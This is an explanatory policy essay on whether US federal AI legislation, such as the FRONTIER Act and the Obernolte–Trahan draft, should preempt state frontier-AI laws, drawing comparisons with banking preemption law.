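After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the states more power over national banks. It ended the special treatment of the banks' subsidiaries, which Michigan had contested unsuccessfully in *Watters*, and wrote the *Cuomo* ruling into the statute. A state consumer finance law is now preempted mainly if it discriminates against national banks or significantly interferes with their powers. The OCC has to judge such laws case by case, which makes it harder to repeat the blanket exemption of 2004, after which national banks made riskier mortgages.

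A preemption test based on how much a state law interferes with an industry creates uncertainty. New York requires banks to pay at least 2% interest on the money that mortgage borrowers set aside for taxes and insurance. Bank of America refused, and an appeals court agreed that federal law displaced the requirement. In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back because the lower court had not examined how much the law interfered with banking in practice. Under a similar test for AI, developers might have to litigate one state law at a time.

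### Removing state rules without replacing them

The first major federal attempt to preempt state AI laws would not have created a federal supervisor. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws. The Senate made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money, then removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

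President Trump then tried to act without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted.

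The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state AI laws. *Cuomo* gives that argument some support, since the Court rejected the OCC's own regulation against state lawsuits. But the administration can influence state law without winning in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge had ruled. The group complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements.

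### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which did include a supervisor. CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI models, would license private "independent verification organizations", and every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to audit its safety practices. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes fines of up to $1 million a day and protection for whistleblowers.

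CAISI would be authorized to receive $100 million a year, compared with its current $15 million, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It could also pay technical experts more than normal federal salaries. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, because an authorization only permits spending.

In exchange, the draft would have displaced state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI, their general laws, and ordinary lawsuits over faulty products. The preemption and the audits would both have expired after three years, according to the bill text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress did nothing, the states would have regained their powers just as the federal audits stopped.

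Trahan's office described California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws as "federalized" rather than preempted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill made no such distinction. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI judged the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

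### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors introduced a new bill with narrower preemption on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge instead of CAISI. The strictest duties would apply to developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

Each of these companies would have to retain a licensed verifier and give it access to records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any faults, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were adequate. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an accident.

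A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the secretary of commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days, and it could take effect without a hearing if the danger was too urgent to wait for one. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

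These emergency powers are stronger than any US state has, and they cover models that a company uses only internally. The continuing supervision is weaker, because federal officials could read the verifiers' reports and supporting material but would have no right under the bill to test a model or question engineers directly. The developer would also choose its verifier. The main safeguard is that a verifier could lose its licence if it approved models that turned out to be unsafe.

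The bill authorizes no specific sum for the new office, and the fees it provides for would cover only the cost of registering developers. The text supports the criticism in the title of *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, since the under secretary's post appears only in the list of definitions. The bill also omits the June draft's special pay for experts. It would give a supervisor wide powers without the staff to use them well.

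| Proposal | Supervisor | Main powers | Money | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | None | None | Mostly laws that don't single out AI |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | CAISI | License auditors and order extra audits | $100 million a year authorized, plus fees | Laws on AI use and general laws, with other powers returning after three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under secretary of commerce | License verifiers; the secretary can suspend models | Registration fees, no sum authorized | Laws on AI use, children and state procurement, and general laws |
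| Senate draft, September 2026 | Undecided | Block unsafe models, subject to court review | Unpublished | Unclear without a text, but the draft would override state AI laws |

### What states would lose under the FRONTIER Act

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" could exempt laws already in force, such as California's SB 53, or it could cover any duty that goes beyond federal law. Unlike in the June draft, the preemption would never expire.

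The preemption also protects anyone who builds an AI model, while most of the bill's requirements apply only to large developers. A company that trained a model slightly below the size threshold could therefore be free of both state and federal rules on these subjects. A laboratory that had spent billions of dollars but earned less than $50 million would also escape most of the federal requirements. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even if cheaper training methods made smaller models more dangerous.

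However, the three areas don't obviously include direct safety standards. A state could argue that it may still forbid the release of a dangerous model or order a shutdown, as California's advisers proposed in November, because such a rule requires no report or audit. A court might find that the rule obstructs the federal scheme. If the court didn't, the bill would displace the mildest state laws but still allow much stricter ones.

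Timing creates another gap. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply at once, but developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. The rules for licensing verifiers could take six months to write, and assessments would begin up to a year after the under secretary licensed the first suitable verifier. If the bill displaced existing state laws, developers could spend a year or more with few continuing duties, although the secretary could still issue emergency orders. Thrifts in Texas and Arkansas took advantage of a similar gap in supervision when their supervisors didn't move to Dallas.

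In one important respect, the federal rules would be stricter than the California law they would replace, at least when they took effect. SB 53 requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours.

State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. They could choose to receive incident reports and verifiers' findings, and could sue developers for breaking the federal law. They would have more information than New York had in *Cuomo*, but they would be enforcing federal rules rather than their own. Their lawsuits would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

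### From ceiling to floor

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now supports the bill, according to a release from the Office of Lori Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Employees could report serious incidents confidentially, as any member of the public could, but the bill drops the June draft's protection against retaliation.

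Senators were negotiating separately. Their September draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan reports that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training runs. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside the laboratories would bring the United States closer to the dedicated supervision that Wills and Bennett recommend. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", and Anthropic does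 have a commercial interest in how the rules are written.

By then the Democrats had won the midterm elections, and they will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On 19 November Trahan called for changing the FRONTIER Act's requirements from a maximum to a minimum, so that more protective state laws would remain in force.

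If federal law sets only a floor, someone must decide whether a state's law is more protective. A state might require faster reports than the federal law does but impose smaller fines. In consumer finance, Congress let a federal agency make such judgements, and an AI law could do the same.

As of early December, none of these proposals had become law. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced, and President Trump could veto a version that leaves the states more power than the administration wants.

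### The case for a federal ceiling

The most common argument for preemption is that complying with conflicting state laws is expensive. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act promise developers a "single, clear national standard", in the words of a release from Jay Obernolte's office. Even a company that can obey every state's laws has to pay lawyers to compare them and staff to file the reports.

There is little evidence that state laws on frontier models conflict, since a developer can satisfy both California and New York by meeting the shorter reporting deadline. Obernolte and Trahan accepted each deadline in turn, using California's 15 days in their June draft and New York's 72 hours in their July bill. The California laws that Trahan's office singled out for removal cover summaries of training data and the labelling of AI-generated images, sound and video. Those laws impose costs, particularly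 on small companies, but the costs aren't evidence that state laws conflict.

Counts of state AI laws overstate the patchwork that frontier developers face. States adopted more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2025, according to Built In, which cites the National Conference of State Legislatures. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect children, buy software and regulate how people use AI, so it would do little about complaints on those subjects. If conflicting definitions or duplicate reports became a serious problem, Congress could require a single form and set of definitions without removing states' power to ask for more.

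A second complaint is that state AI laws can affect people who didn't elect the legislators who passed them. Developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so a California law can govern what people use in Texas. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by Obernolte and Trahan in Bloomberg Government, adds that the risks also cross state lines.

This argument has force, but it supports a national law more than a national ceiling. The Constitution allows a state's rules to have large effects elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law banning the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. Congress, which represents the whole country, can override California if it thinks the state has gone too far. Until it does, removing California's rules would give Texans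 no more say over developers and leave them with less protection.

Scarce expertise is a better reason for centralization, as the handful of posts in California and New York suggests. But it supports having a single team of examiners, and bank law shows that states can keep their own rules even when only the federal government examines. The argument also depends on funding the federal team. If the federal office had no budget, the shortage of experts would be used to justify removing state officials without hiring federal ones.

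Supporters of preemption can also argue that the federal government holds the information needed for supervision. Judging whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack may require classified information, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to share with state officials. An executive order in June 2026 directed the National Security Agency and others to work with volunteer developers to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI (Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026)).

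Most of the information that state frontier laws require comes from developers' own files, not from intelligence agencies. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports, so its sponsors evidently trust them with that information. Security is a good reason to keep classified tests in federal hands and to limit copies of sensitive documents, but a weak reason to stop a state from requiring a developer to publish a safety plan.

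### The states' case

States argue that they can experiment with laws that others can copy if they work, and that the damage is limited if they fail. Federal legislators have borrowed from the states. Trahan's office described the June draft as raising leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers to national standards, so Congress had existing laws to work from because California had legislated first.

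So far the states have tested how to write a law more than whether it works. California's and New York's rules are so similar that comparing them would reveal little, and much of the evidence is confidential. If an experiment fails and a dangerous model escapes, the harm may also spread to other states. State experiments are therefore more useful for auditing methods and reporting rules than for deciding whether to release a model that could kill many people.

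The states' easiest claim to support is that they act faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier AI laws while Congress enacted none. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in Congress but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). This record also favours letting states keep their powers after a federal law passes, because Congress might take years to update it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and prevent legislators from dealing with new harms.

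A state that passes a law quickly may still be slow to enforce it. New York has been slow to staff its oversight office, and Colorado replaced its law two years after passing it. A federal bill that took longer to pass but provided $100 million a year could put examiners to work sooner than 50 state legislatures that have no money to hire them.

State attorneys general can also act when federal officials are captured by industry, short of staff or under orders to be lenient. Trahan's office argues for joint enforcement on this ground, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The evidence from the bank studies is mixed. State examiners were usually more lenient than federal ones, but after 2004 state lending laws protected borrowers whom the federal supervisor had not.

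The protection depends on whether the second authority can act independently. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US attorney general could suspend a state's lawsuit by filing one over the same violations, and a weak federal settlement might then end the matter. Allowing the state to continue under its own law would strengthen its position, but the company might then be punished twice for one mistake.

Finally, states argue that their voters have consented to these laws. Californians elected the legislature that passed SB 53, and many of the AI developers' engineers, neighbours and potential victims live in the state. This is a strong objection to an executive order that tries to remove such a law, because Congress never voted for the order, but a weaker one to a federal statute, since Californians also elect members of Congress.

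Polls show that Americans want AI regulated, but it is less clear from them which level of government Americans want to do it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far, but the question didn't distinguish between federal and state government. In a YouGov poll late that year for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigned against preemption, about three times as many voters opposed as supported Congress stopping states from regulating AI. Voters who opposed this could still prefer a well-funded federal supervisor to 50 state ones.
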